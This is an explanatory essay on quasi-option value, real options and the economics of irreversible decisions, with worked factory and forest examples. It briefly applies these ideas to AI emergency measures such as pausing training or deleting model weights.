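# Option value and the economics of irreversible decisions under uncertainty

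## What makes a decision irreversible?

An irreversible decision is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only at high cost, after a long delay or with a poor chance of success. Examples include draining a geyser, building a steel plant and letting a species die out. Economists began developing a theory of such decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, first for wilderness land and later for business investment. Their central finding is that when the consequences of an act are uncertain and better information is coming, the freedom to decide later has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison omits. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some choices, such as halting the training of a powerful model or destroying one, may be hard to reverse.

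### The ordinary rule and where it misleads

The ordinary comparison uses expected value and net present value. The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, so an even chance of $150 or $50 has an expected value of $100. Net present value extends this to results that arrive at different times. Later money counts for less because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. At 10 percent a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today. A project's net present value is its expected receipts, discounted in this way, minus its discounted costs. Business schools teach students to go ahead with any project whose net present value is not negative.

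*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an imaginary factory to show how the rule goes wrong. The factory costs $800 to build and nothing to run, and it makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent. The expected price is $100 every year, so the sales are worth $1,100 today and the net present value of building is $300. The firm should therefore build, according to the rule.

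The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. It would lose the first year's sale. There is a 50% chance that it would never build or spend the $800, and a 50% chance that it would pay $800 next year for a factory whose widgets sell at $150. Averaged and discounted to today, this plan is worth $386, or $86 more than building at once. The rule went wrong because it compared building now with never building. Pindyck points out that the rule would be correct if those were the only choices.

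Three features of the example produce the $86, and the advantage of waiting disappears if any one of them goes:

- **Uncertainty.** If the price were sure to stay at $100, waiting would only push a $300 gain back by a year, which cuts it to about $273.
- **Irreversibility.** Suppose the builder would take the factory back next year, before any further production, for the full $800. Building at once would then be worth about $414. The firm would collect the first year's $100 and could still escape if the price fell.
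- **Learning.** If the price moved but the firm could not find out which way before it had to decide, it would be building next year as blindly as today, and waiting would again be worth only $273.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the same three conditions. On the last, it states that there is nothing to gain from delay if delay cannot resolve the ignorance.

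### Two ideas with nearly the same name

The firm in the example simply averages dollars, so the $86 does not depend on risk aversion. This distinguishes it from an older idea that economists came to call option value, which Weisbrod (1964) introduced in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*. A person who may never visit a park can still value being able to. Later research traced this value to risk aversion, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) reports in *Quasi-Option Value*. A risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same expected value, and would pay to keep the park available much as people pay for insurance. Option value in this sense is awkward to use because, according to the OECD chapter, it can be negative as well as positive, and estimating it requires some knowledge of the preferences of the people concerned.

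In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described a different value, one that exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher named it quasi-option value, meaning the extra value of not committing now that comes from being able to learn before choosing later. The $86 is an example. People who speak of "option value" in debates about AI usually mean this 1974 idea.

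### How irreversible?

So far, the firm could recover either nothing or everything by reselling the factory. Most real cases lie in between. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, measure reversibility as the share of the outlay, from 0 to 1, that a firm gets back when it reverses an investment. They regard complete reversibility as a fiction, because there is nearly always a gap between what a firm recovers by dismantling a project and what it must pay to set the project up again. They also find that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with completely reversible ones.

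Suppose the factory in Pindyck's example can be resold next year, but for less than the $800 it cost. Building at once is then better than waiting only if the resale price is more than $740, so a loss on resale of more than $60, or 7.5 percent, makes waiting the better choice. Below $550 the right to resell is worthless, because the factory is worth that much to its owner even at the low widget price. These figures come from one invented example, but they show that it can be a mistake to treat a mostly reversible decision as fully reversible.

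How hard an act is to undo can be measured in time as well as money. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe how clear-cutting an old forest leads to a different plant community, with something like the original returning only after centuries, if at all. Whether that counts as irreversible depends on the time horizon. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, distinguish a categorical sense of the word, in which no reversal is possible, from a relative sense tied to a period people care about. Two influential papers on climate tipping points in their review use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that takes 500 years to reverse is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible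 on the ethical one. About three quarters of the 91 papers that Buhr and colleagues examined closely used the terms "irreversibility" or "reversibility" without defining them.

The third measure is the chance that an attempt to reverse the decision succeeds. Engineers can remove a dam, but that will not restore the valley it flooded. Sediment has settled behind the dam, and the banks may have slid into the water, as Fisher and Krutilla report of the Brownlee Reservoir above Hells Canyon in the western United States. The three measures can give different results for the same decision. Repealing a law costs little and can take an afternoon, but a legislature may be very unlikely to do it.

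### What stands in the way of undoing

Some acts are physically irreversible because no existing technique can undo them. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which could either remain a natural spectacle or supply steam for power stations. If Congress protects the geysers and the country later needs the energy badly enough, Congress can repeal the law. If engineers extract the superheated water, the underground pressure falls, the geysers stop, and nobody can restart them.

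A decision is economically irreversible to the extent that its costs are sunk, meaning that the money cannot be recovered. Pindyck notes that a steel plant can make only steel, so when demand for steel drops, the plant is worth less to other steel companies too, and selling it recovers little. Money spent on advertising is also sunk. Even office computers, which any firm could use, resell for well below their purchase price, even when new. Such losses can ruin an investor, but Fisher and Krutilla doubt that most of them matter much to society. They compare an unwise investment in a factory to the death of one animal in a healthy population. They suggest that the economic equivalent of extinction would be the loss of all the information needed to build such equipment again.

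A decision can also be irreversible for political reasons. A government that takes on a power in an emergency could give it back quickly and at little expense, but the people who decide whether to do so may prefer to keep it. Fisher and Krutilla count the Yellowstone law as reversible because no technical obstacle prevents repeal. That assumption is reasonable for a park but less safe for powers that benefit whoever holds them.

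Some uses of the word "irreversible" do not fit these headings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, divides the word's uses into thermodynamic, medical and economic ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in the working paper *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), sets the economists' conception beside one from environmental ethics. On the ethical view, the loss of a species of tiger is irreversible because tigers are unlike anything else and people do not value them on the same scale as money. This is a serious point about such losses, but it does not imply any particular degree of caution, whereas the economic conception can at least in principle yield a figure.

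### The objection that every act is irreversible

Sunstein also points out that every loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs one way. A man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Caution causes such losses too. If a government delays oil drilling in Alaska for five years, people permanently lose the use they would have made of the oil in those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it. Under a narrow enough description every act is irreversible, and the term then can't help anyone choose between them.

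Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, has used this objection against proposals to delay AI. In February 2024, another contributor to his running thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), argued that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, so developers should take time to learn before training the most powerful systems. Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes merely tend to be less reversible than small ones. The argument therefore seemed to him to amount to a general rule in favour of delaying large changes. He said such a rule would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

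Fisher and Krutilla answered the first half of this objection in 1983. They agreed that nobody can "untake" a decision, but said that people can repair the effects of some decisions and not of others. A manufacturer who makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, but one who has built too large a plant is stuck with it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, turns this into a practical test of how much of an act's effect would remain if we came to regret it and changed our behaviour.

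Graham-Tomasi gives a more exact version, drawn from earlier work by Jones and Ostroy. Let *G*(*x*, *s*, *k*) be the set of positions that one can reach from position *x*, in circumstances *s*, at a switching cost of no more than *k*. Then *x* is at least as flexible as *x′* if *G*(*x*, *s*, *k*) contains all of *G*(*x′*, *s*, *k*), for every *s* and every *k*. This means that whatever happens, and whatever one is willing to spend, every position within reach of *x′* is also within reach of *x*. The test is how far an act narrows later choices. The tennis player can do nearly everything tomorrow that he could have done had he worked. People can still extract oil after leaving it in the ground for five years, but they cannot put it back once they have burned it. The lost afternoon and the five years without oil still count, but as costs of waiting, like the first year's widget sale in Pindyck's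 example.

The definition doesn't rank two positions whenever each allows an option that the other rules out, as happens in many hard choices.

A change's size and its reversibility are separate properties, which answers the charge that option value is only a prejudice against large changes. Losing a wisdom tooth, to use Sunstein's example, is permanent but hardly matters. The industrial revolution is a better point for Barnett, because a change can narrow later choices without making delay wise. There must also be something to learn and someone able to act on it. A contributor to the same thread doubted that people in the eighteenth century could have used the extra information, but thought that delay might have been right if they could. The contributor added that a good outcome does not prove that caution would have been a mistake beforehand. Barnett's more recent *Why I reject the longtermist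 argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes a different case, based mainly on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people now alive. That case concerns what people would lose by waiting, and it could be true however irreversible AI turns out to be.

### The AI terms, and three emergency measures

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. Training adjusts the weights step by step in response to large amounts of data, which can take months. Developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after an interruption. Because weights are easy to copy, deleting one copy changes little while another exists. Deleting the last copy is closer to the case that Fisher and Krutilla compared with extinction, though a developer who still has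 the data and the code can train a similar model again.

Suppose a government or a company has reason to think that a model is causing serious harm, or soon will. Either might pause training or delete the model's weights, and a government might take over the compute. The obstacles to reversing each step differ. Developers can restart a paused run from its last checkpoint, but they can't recover the lost months. The owner of a data centre under government control gets it back only when the government gives up control. If no copy of the deleted weights survives, developers can replace the model only by paying for another training run, which may not produce quite the same one.

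## Why is keeping a choice open worth something?

Pindyck's firm gains by waiting because next year it will know the price of widgets and will still be free to build. Arrow and Fisher (1974) had already described this kind of gain for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs reduces its net benefit in certain important cases. Michael Hanemann, an economist at Berkeley, later put their model into simpler notation, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use that notation to explain the model in *Option Value*.

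### Two planners and one tract of land

A planner must decide how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much later. Let *d*₁ be the share developed now and *d*₂ the further share developed later. In the simplest version, each is either 0 or 1. Development is irreversible, so if *d*₁ = 1, the land is developed in both periods. If *d*₁ = 0, the planner can still choose later whether to develop it.

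The benefit in the first period, *B*₁(*d*₁), is known. The benefit in the second period is *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, *θ*), where *θ* stands for whatever the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine. Both count all the benefits of the land, whether developed or left wild. The planner wants to maximize the expected total benefit over the two periods.

Now compare two planners who face the same land and the same odds. The informed planner will find out *θ* before the later decision. The uninformed planner will not, or behaves as if no news were coming. If they develop at once, both expect

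V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means expected value. The news is useless to them because they have nothing left to decide. If they wait, the uninformed planner has to pick whichever later use of the land looks better on average:

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The informed planner picks the better use after hearing the news:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and "E". The uninformed planner takes averages and then chooses the best, while the informed planner chooses the best in each case and then averages. Choosing last can never do worse, since the informed planner is always free to ignore the news and copy the other. (Mathematicians know this as an instance of Jensen's inequality.) Quasi-option value is the difference:

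Quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V∗(0).

Both terms have a 0 in the brackets, so Hanemann's definition measures what the news is worth to someone who has not developed the land.

### The forest

Suppose developing a forest yields 10 now and 50 later, with the later amount already discounted. If the forest stays, it yields nothing now, and later it will prove to be worth 100, with probability 0.4, or 0, with probability 0.6.

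Developing now is worth 10 + 50 = 60. If the uninformed planner waits, they can either keep the forest for good, which is worth 40 on average, or develop it later, which is worth 50. Both are worth less than 60, so the uninformed planner develops now. The informed planner can wait, then keep the forest if it proves valuable and develop it if it doesn't. That plan is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so the informed planner waits. Quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with information and without it, 70 − 50 = 20, which is enough to reverse the decision here.

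The 20 comes entirely from the case in which the forest proves valuable. If it proves worthless, both planners, having waited, develop it and get 50. If it proves valuable, the informed planner keeps a forest worth 100, while the uninformed one clears it for 50. That gain of 50 has a probability of 0.4, so the expected gain is 20. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the same quantity as the expected loss from having made a choice one would reverse if one could.

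As in the factory example, the value of waiting does not come from risk aversion. Waiting is the riskier plan, because it ends with either 100 or 50, while immediate development gives a sure 60. A planner who cared only about the worst possible outcome would clear the forest today.

Immediate development can still be the better choice when quasi-option value is positive. When development looks better on average for the second period, as it does here, the advantage of waiting in Fisher and Hanemann's algebra is *B*₁(0) − *B*₁(1) plus quasi-option value. For the forest this is 0 − 10 + 20 = 10. If immediate development yielded 25 instead of 10, the advantage would be −5 and the planner should go ahead, even though development is irreversible and better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher wrote in 1974 that irreversibility reduces the benefits of development, "which are then balanced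 against costs in the usual way". Real-options economists later expressed this kind of hurdle as a required ratio of benefit to cost.

### How good does the news have to be?

The informed planner in the example learns the forest's value with certainty, which few real surveys could offer. If a survey gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the forest is valuable, it has a 44 percent chance of reporting that the forest is valuable. That report would raise the chance that the forest is valuable from 40 to about 73 percent, and the planner should keep it. The opposite report would lower the chance to about 14 percent, and the planner should develop. Waiting for this survey is worth exactly 60, the same as developing now.

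If the survey is right only 60 percent of the time, a favourable report raises the chance of the forest being valuable to just 50 percent. Keeping the forest is then worth no more than developing it, so no report can improve the planner's decision. Quasi-option value falls to zero, even though the survey provides some information about the forest.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, calls one source of news more informative than another only if a decision-maker would do at least as well with it in every decision problem, whatever their preferences. By this definition, perfect information is more informative than any other source, and any source is more informative than no news.

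### Henry's road

Claude Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that could run through public forests. The planners can spare the forests now and still cut them down later, but they cannot get the old forests back once they build through them.

Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, a result he called the irreversibility effect. People have confused his idea with Weisbrod's older one partly because he used the term "option value" in his other paper that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

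A planner who works with averages and ignores future news can err only by developing too soon. In Hanemann's notation, this planner values developing now correctly, because V(1) is the same with or without news, but may undervalue waiting, because V∗(0) is never more than V̂(0). So anyone who would wait based on averages would also wait after allowing for news. In the forest example, a planner who uses averages and one who allows for news both develop now if the chance of a valuable forest is below 0.2, and both wait if it is above 0.6. Between those figures, the planner who uses averages develops while the other waits, and if news is in fact coming, developing is the wrong choice.

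Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the mistake of using averages. The mistake is natural because averaging is correct whenever the planner has to settle everything at the start. Laboratory subjects seem to do better. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, studied how people's choices changed when they could expect more information, and found strong support for Henry's effect.

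### A correction, to be made once

An analyst who has only the averages can correct the calculation by subtracting the value of the flexibility that development destroys. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this deduction a shadow tax, a tax that exists only in the calculation. With a tax of 20, developing the forest now is worth 60 − 20 = 40. Waiting is worth 50 on the averages, so the analyst waits. Waiting is better by 10, as it is in the full calculation, where waiting is worth 70 and developing 60.

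The correction belongs only in a calculation that ignores learning. An analyst who has already worked out what to do after each possible piece of news has included the 20 in the 70, and adding it again would give 90. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had written that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis rather than an input to it. By contrast, the value that people place on a forest's mere existence does belong in the sum as a separate item.

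They disagree with the suggestion in Freeman's 1984 article that quasi-option value can be negative, which they trace to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net advantage of waiting. Suppose the chance that the forest proves valuable is only 0.1. Waiting is then worth 55 with the news and 50 without it, so quasi-option value, the value of the news to a planner who waits, is 5. But developing now is still worth 60, so the net advantage of waiting is −5.

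### What would a planner pay for the news?

The most a planner should pay to learn the forest's value is the worth of the best plan with that news minus the worth of the best plan without it. This difference is the value of information in the whole problem, and it can be smaller than the quasi-option value. In the original example, the best plan with news is to wait, worth 70, and the best plan without news is to develop now, worth 60. The news is therefore worth 10, half of the quasi-option value.

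The size of the gap depends on what each planner would do:

| Chance that the forest proves valuable | Develop now | Wait without news | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Value of information in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 15 |

At a chance of 0.1, both planners develop at once, so the news is worth nothing to them. At 0.7, both wait and the two measures agree. At 0.4, the news changes the first decision from developing to waiting. Without news, developing now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 50, so a planner who switches to waiting gives up a plan worth 60. Graham-Tomasi shows that the gap between the two measures in this case equals the difference between those values, 60 − 50 = 10.

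Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always equal to or greater than the value of information in the whole problem. The abstract of Hanemann (1989), *Information and the concept of option value*, describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information, which a reader could easily mistake for an upper bound.

The difference affects how much to spend on research. A planner who has not yet decided should pay up to 10 for a perfect survey of the forest. A planner who has already passed up immediate development should pay up to 20, because the alternative is now worth only 50. An agency that has not yet decided but uses the quasi-option value as its research budget could therefore spend more on the survey than it is worth.

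The same gap appears in Pindyck's factory example. Waiting is worth $86 more than building at once. This is the value of information in the whole problem, and it counts as quasi-option value only in a loose sense. Hanemann's definition compares waiting for the news with waiting a year and building without it, which gives about $114 ($386.36 less $272.73). Fisher argued in his 1997 paper that quasi-option value is the same as what real-options theory calls the value of being able to postpone an investment. His algebra works if the planner would wait even without news. In the forest example the planner would not, and the two values are 20 and 10.

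Authors also use different baselines. Mäler compares the informed planner's 70 with the 40 from keeping the forest permanently, which would make quasi-option value 30. All of these figures lead to the same decision if the analyst adds each one to the baseline it came from, but a quasi-option value is of little use without its baseline.

### An attempt at a real figure

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a wild relative of maize that grows in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain region in Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major maize viruses. If breeders could use it to breed perennial maize, farmers could grow the crop more cheaply. Developing the land might have destroyed the plant before anyone found it.

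They assumed a 25 percent chance that preservation would yield any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that development would, up to $7 billion. Development therefore had a much higher expected benefit in the second period, $3.111 billion against $0.763 billion for preservation. Quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. An analyst using averages would have approved it for any immediate advantage.

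The example is partly hypothetical. Supply and demand are based on published estimates for the United States, but the odds and the benefits of development are assumptions, so $0.328 billion isn't a valuation of the Sierra. The example shows that an option can be worth a lot even when the use it protects will probably prove less valuable than the alternative. Preservation had about a quarter of the expected value of development, but there was some chance that it would turn out to be much better, and only a planner who had kept the land wild could take advantage of that.

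### What the proofs assume

The 1974 results depend on certain conditions, one of which concerns the choice itself. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) established the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. Benefits are linear if every hectare developed adds the same amount. In that case, if one hectare is worth developing, they all are, so the planner still chooses between everything and nothing.

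Many real choices are about how much to develop. For these cases, Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect by distance from the most flexible position, which for land is to develop nothing yet. The effect holds if a planner who expects better information chooses a point at least as close to that position as a planner who expects worse information.

Graham-Tomasi proved a version of the effect for benefits with diminishing returns, where each further hectare adds less than the one before. A planner who will learn the truth develops no more land now than one who won't, and strictly less if there is some chance of news that would make the larger amount a mistake. Mäler's version allows for imperfect news. It requires that the benefits of the two periods add up, that both show diminishing returns, and that today's development affects later benefits only by setting a minimum for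 the total area developed. Under those conditions, better information never increases the amount of land that should be developed now. The effect can fail if those conditions don't hold, or if people can restore the land at a cost.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that new information arrives whatever the planner does with the land, so the planner can learn by waiting. They defend this assumption for wild land by arguing that people discover a plant's medicinal value by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. In their 1985 note, they add that research is worth paying for only if it costs less than the expected value of the information. If people could learn only by developing the land, the case for some development now would be stronger.

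The model also has a single decision-maker. No rival can clear the forest or take the profits while the planner waits, and whoever decides later has the same aims and is free to act on new information. This assumption was reasonable for Arrow and Fisher, who were writing about public land under one authority. It doesn't hold for a firm whose competitor may build first, or for a government that may be out of office when the information arrives.

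Finally, the planner needs probabilities. The 20 in the forest example depends on the 0.4 probability, and a low enough probability reverses the decision. The proof that quasi-option value is never negative holds for any probabilities, but it does not show whether the value is large enough to justify waiting.

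## How large must the benefit of an irreversible act be?

The benefit must cover both the cost of the act and the value of being able to postpone it. Economists who study business investment value this ability to wait by treating it like a financial option. A call option on a share is the right, without the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has much the same right, since it can pay the construction cost now or later to get the factory. Stewart Myers, a finance economist, named such rights "real options" in 1977.

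Building the factory uses up the option to build it later. In Pindyck's widget example, the right to build is worth $386 today, which is the value of the plan to wait. A firm that builds at once spends $800 and gives up this right, so the full cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 that the factory's sales are worth. The $386 is a real cost even though no money changes hands, because firms buy and sell such rights, for instance as patents and mineral leases, and a right has no resale value once its owner has used it.

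Pindyck calculates that the firm should build the factory immediately if it costs less than $642, because waiting would then lose more in first-year sales than it would gain in protection against a low price. At $642, the expected sales of $1,100 are 1.71 times the cost. This ratio of benefit to cost is the threshold in the example, above which the firm should take the irreversible step at once.

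### The threshold formula

The price of widgets changes only once, but McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a harder problem, in which a project's value keeps changing and the planner can wait indefinitely. Their opening example is a canal that would irreparably damage Everglades National Park. Their model shows how far the benefits must exceed the costs before a government should build the canal. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), became a starting point for real-options theory, which Dixit and Pindyck brought to a wide audience with their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*.

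Let *I* be the cost of the project, which is fixed and sunk. *V* now stands for what the project's benefits would be worth, discounted to the present, if it went ahead today. The planner knows today's *V* but not its future path. Each year *V* changes by a random percentage, and the average and spread of these changes stay the same over time. (Mathematicians call this process geometric Brownian motion.) The planner should act as soon as *V* reaches the level *V*∗, where

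V∗/I = β/(β − 1)

and

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today.
- *δ* is the payout rate, meaning what the finished project would yield each year as a share of its value. A planner who waits goes without this yield, much as the holder of a call option goes without the dividends on the share.
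- *σ* is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in *V*. With a volatility of 20 percent, the change in *V* lies within about 20 percentage points of its average in roughly two years out of three.
- *β* summarizes the other three. It is always above 1 if the payout rate is positive. A large *β* puts the threshold close to 1, and a *β* close to 1 makes the threshold very high.

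The formula comes from valuing the option. An option pays nothing while its owner holds it, so its value has to grow at the rate *r* on average. A value of the form A·V^β, where A is a constant, meets this condition if β solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, and the expression above is the positive solution. At the threshold, the option must be worth what the owner gets by using it, so A·V∗^β = V∗ − I. The two values must also rise with V at the same rate there, or the owner could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. This gives β·A·V∗^(β−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V∗/β = V∗ − I, which rearranges to the formula for the threshold.

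Suppose the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent, so *r* − *δ* = 0. If volatility is 20 percent, then σ² = 0.04 and β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the benefits must be worth twice the cost. If volatility is 40 percent, then σ² = 0.16 and β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 1/2), or about 1.37, and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

A different payout rate changes these answers a good deal. The table keeps the discount rate at 4 percent:

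| Payout rate | No uncertainty | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 3.41 | 6.70 |
| 4% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 8% | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.28 |

With a higher payout rate, waiting means giving up more income, so the threshold is lower. In the first row the threshold is 2 even without uncertainty. The project pays out less than the discount rate, so its value has to grow by 2 percent a year to make up the difference, and a planner gains by letting it grow before paying for the project.

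For a project that costs $100 million, with both rates at 4 percent and volatility at 20 percent, the option is worth $100 million × (*V*/*V∗*)² as long as the benefits, *V*, are below the threshold, *V∗*, of $200 million. If the benefits are worth $150 million today, the option is worth $56.25 million. Acting now would bring a net gain of only $50 million, so the planner should wait. When the benefits reach $200 million, the option and the net gain are both worth $100 million, so the planner no longer has a reason to wait.

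In this example, acting at $150 million loses $6.25 million, about a ninth of the option's value. Acting at $110 million, when the ordinary rule already approves the project, loses two thirds of that value. Few planners could calculate the threshold precisely, but one who misses it by a modest amount loses little.

More uncertainty makes the option more valuable and makes its owner slower to use it. Pindyck suggests that this is why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. The price of oil was falling at the time, while uncertainty about future prices was growing.

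People often quote McDonald and Siegel's result as a rule that benefits must be twice the costs. The factor of 2 holds when *V* has no expected growth or decline and σ² equals the discount rate. In their table, with σ² and the discount rate both at 2 percent, the threshold drops from 2 to 1.2 if *V* tends to shrink by 5 percent a year. They also allow for the risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because someone else brings out a better product. This risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the 20 percent case above, a 5 percent yearly chance of this lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6.

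The model also needs inputs that may be hard to get. If a project produces oil or copper, market prices help analysts estimate how volatile its value is and what discount rate investors require. Markets may not provide this information for a new product unrelated to any existing one, an example Pindyck gives. The planner can still calculate a threshold, but has to choose a discount rate, and no theory identifies the correct one without further assumptions about people's preferences. For a public project such as the canal, *V* itself is only the analysts' best estimate of the gain to society. In such cases the formula is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the threshold than for calculating it precisely.

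### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) showed that volatility is a reason to delay an irreversible investment only because of the bad surprises it may bring. An investor who can take up a project now or one period later should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of such a mistake. The size of the possible gains does not appear in the rule. Economists now call this the bad news principle.

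In Pindyck's example, there is a 50 percent chance that the price of widgets will fall. If it does, a firm that has already invested will own a factory worth $550 that it bought for $800, a loss of $250. Waiting a year avoids this risk, which is worth half of $250, or about $114 after discounting. Waiting also costs the firm $100 in sales but saves it about $73 in interest on the $800, a net cost of about $27. Waiting is therefore better by about $86, the figure Pindyck reached by comparing the plan to invest now with the plan to wait.

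If the high price is $1,000 instead of $150, the net present value of building today rises from $300 to $4,550, but waiting is still better by $86. A firm that waits will build if the price goes up, so it gets nearly all of the larger gain. If the low price is $25 instead of $50, the advantage of waiting grows to $211, even if the high price rises to $175 to keep the average at $100. Bernanke concluded that it can be right to approve a project with a small positive net present value immediately and to delay one with an arbitrarily large net present value.

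"Bad" here means bad for the act. If the act is clearing a forest, bad news would be that the forest is valuable if left standing.

The principle is limited by Bernanke's assumption that the loss from delay is known in advance. In many decisions, that loss depends on how good the outcome would be. If a new medicine might save either a few lives a year or a great many, the larger possibility raises the expected number of lives lost with each month of delay, so the possible gains do affect the decision. Under the principle, a planner leaves out only the gains that would still be available after waiting.

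The uncertainty also has to shrink soon. Bernanke illustrates this with an investor whose beliefs resemble an urn of white and black marbles, where the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a favourable outcome. After each observation, the investor adds one marble of the matching colour. If the urn holds two white and two black marbles, one more white marble raises the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. If it holds fifty of each, the estimate barely moves. An investor with four marbles and one with a hundred begin with the same estimate, but the first expects to learn much more from the next observation and should invest less today.

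Bernanke used the model to explain why investment collapses in some recessions. Suppose energy exporters unexpectedly form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Energy-saving machines will pay off if the cartel survives, and energy-intensive ones will if it breaks up. Firms may then stop buying both kinds for a while, although either would seem a better investment than holding cash.

### When part of the cost comes back

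If the owner can undo an act, the possible mistake that Bernanke's rule weighs against the cost of delay becomes smaller. The cost of delay stays the same, so the act becomes worth taking on weaker evidence. The table below shows how much weaker for the widget factory, if the owner can resell it after a year for a given share of its cost. The second column gives the required ratio of expected sales to cost when the price is equally likely to rise or fall. The third keeps the cost at $800 and gives the required probability that the price will rise.

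| Share of the cost recoverable | Required ratio of benefit to cost | Required chance of a price rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 88% |
| 80% | 1.71 | 81% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 63% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 25% |
| All | 1.00 | None |

If the firm cannot resell, it must be 88 percent sure of a price rise before it builds. If it can recover 95 percent of the cost, a 25 percent chance is enough. If it can recover everything, it should build even if it knows the price will fall, because one year of sales brings in more than a year's interest on the $800.

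Most of the fall in the threshold comes near the bottom of the table. At even odds, the right to recover 80 percent of the cost makes no difference. The threshold factory costs $642, so it would resell for about $514, and the right to resell is worthless at any price of $550 or less.

Davis and Cairns find the same pattern in a model where the price changes and the firm can open and close the project as often as it likes. Their example is a project that costs $1 million and makes 10 million units a year. If the firm can recover its whole outlay, it should open the project when the price reaches 1 cent a unit and close it when the price falls below that. At 1 cent, a year's revenue is $100,000, which just covers a year's interest at 10 percent. The firm does not need to forecast prices, and uncertainty about them does not affect its decision.

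If the firm can recover only 98 percent, it should wait until the price reaches 1.2 cents to open and should not close until the price drops to 0.8 cents. If it can recover nothing, their formula gives an opening price of about 1.4 cents. Losing the first 2 percent therefore accounts for nearly half of the total rise in the opening price. Real losses are usually much larger. Davis and Cairns cite estimates that American manufacturers can recover about 87 percent of their investment and that aerospace firms can recover only about 28 percent.

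A low chance of successful reversal affects the decision in the same way as a low resale price. Suppose the widget firm has an even chance of getting its $800 back after bad news and must otherwise keep a factory worth $550. It recovers $675 on average, so it should build only if the chance of a price rise is at least 76 percent. Someone who acts on weak evidence because the act is reversible is relying on the reversal to work, so the calculation should include the probability that it will.

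### How the two option values fit together

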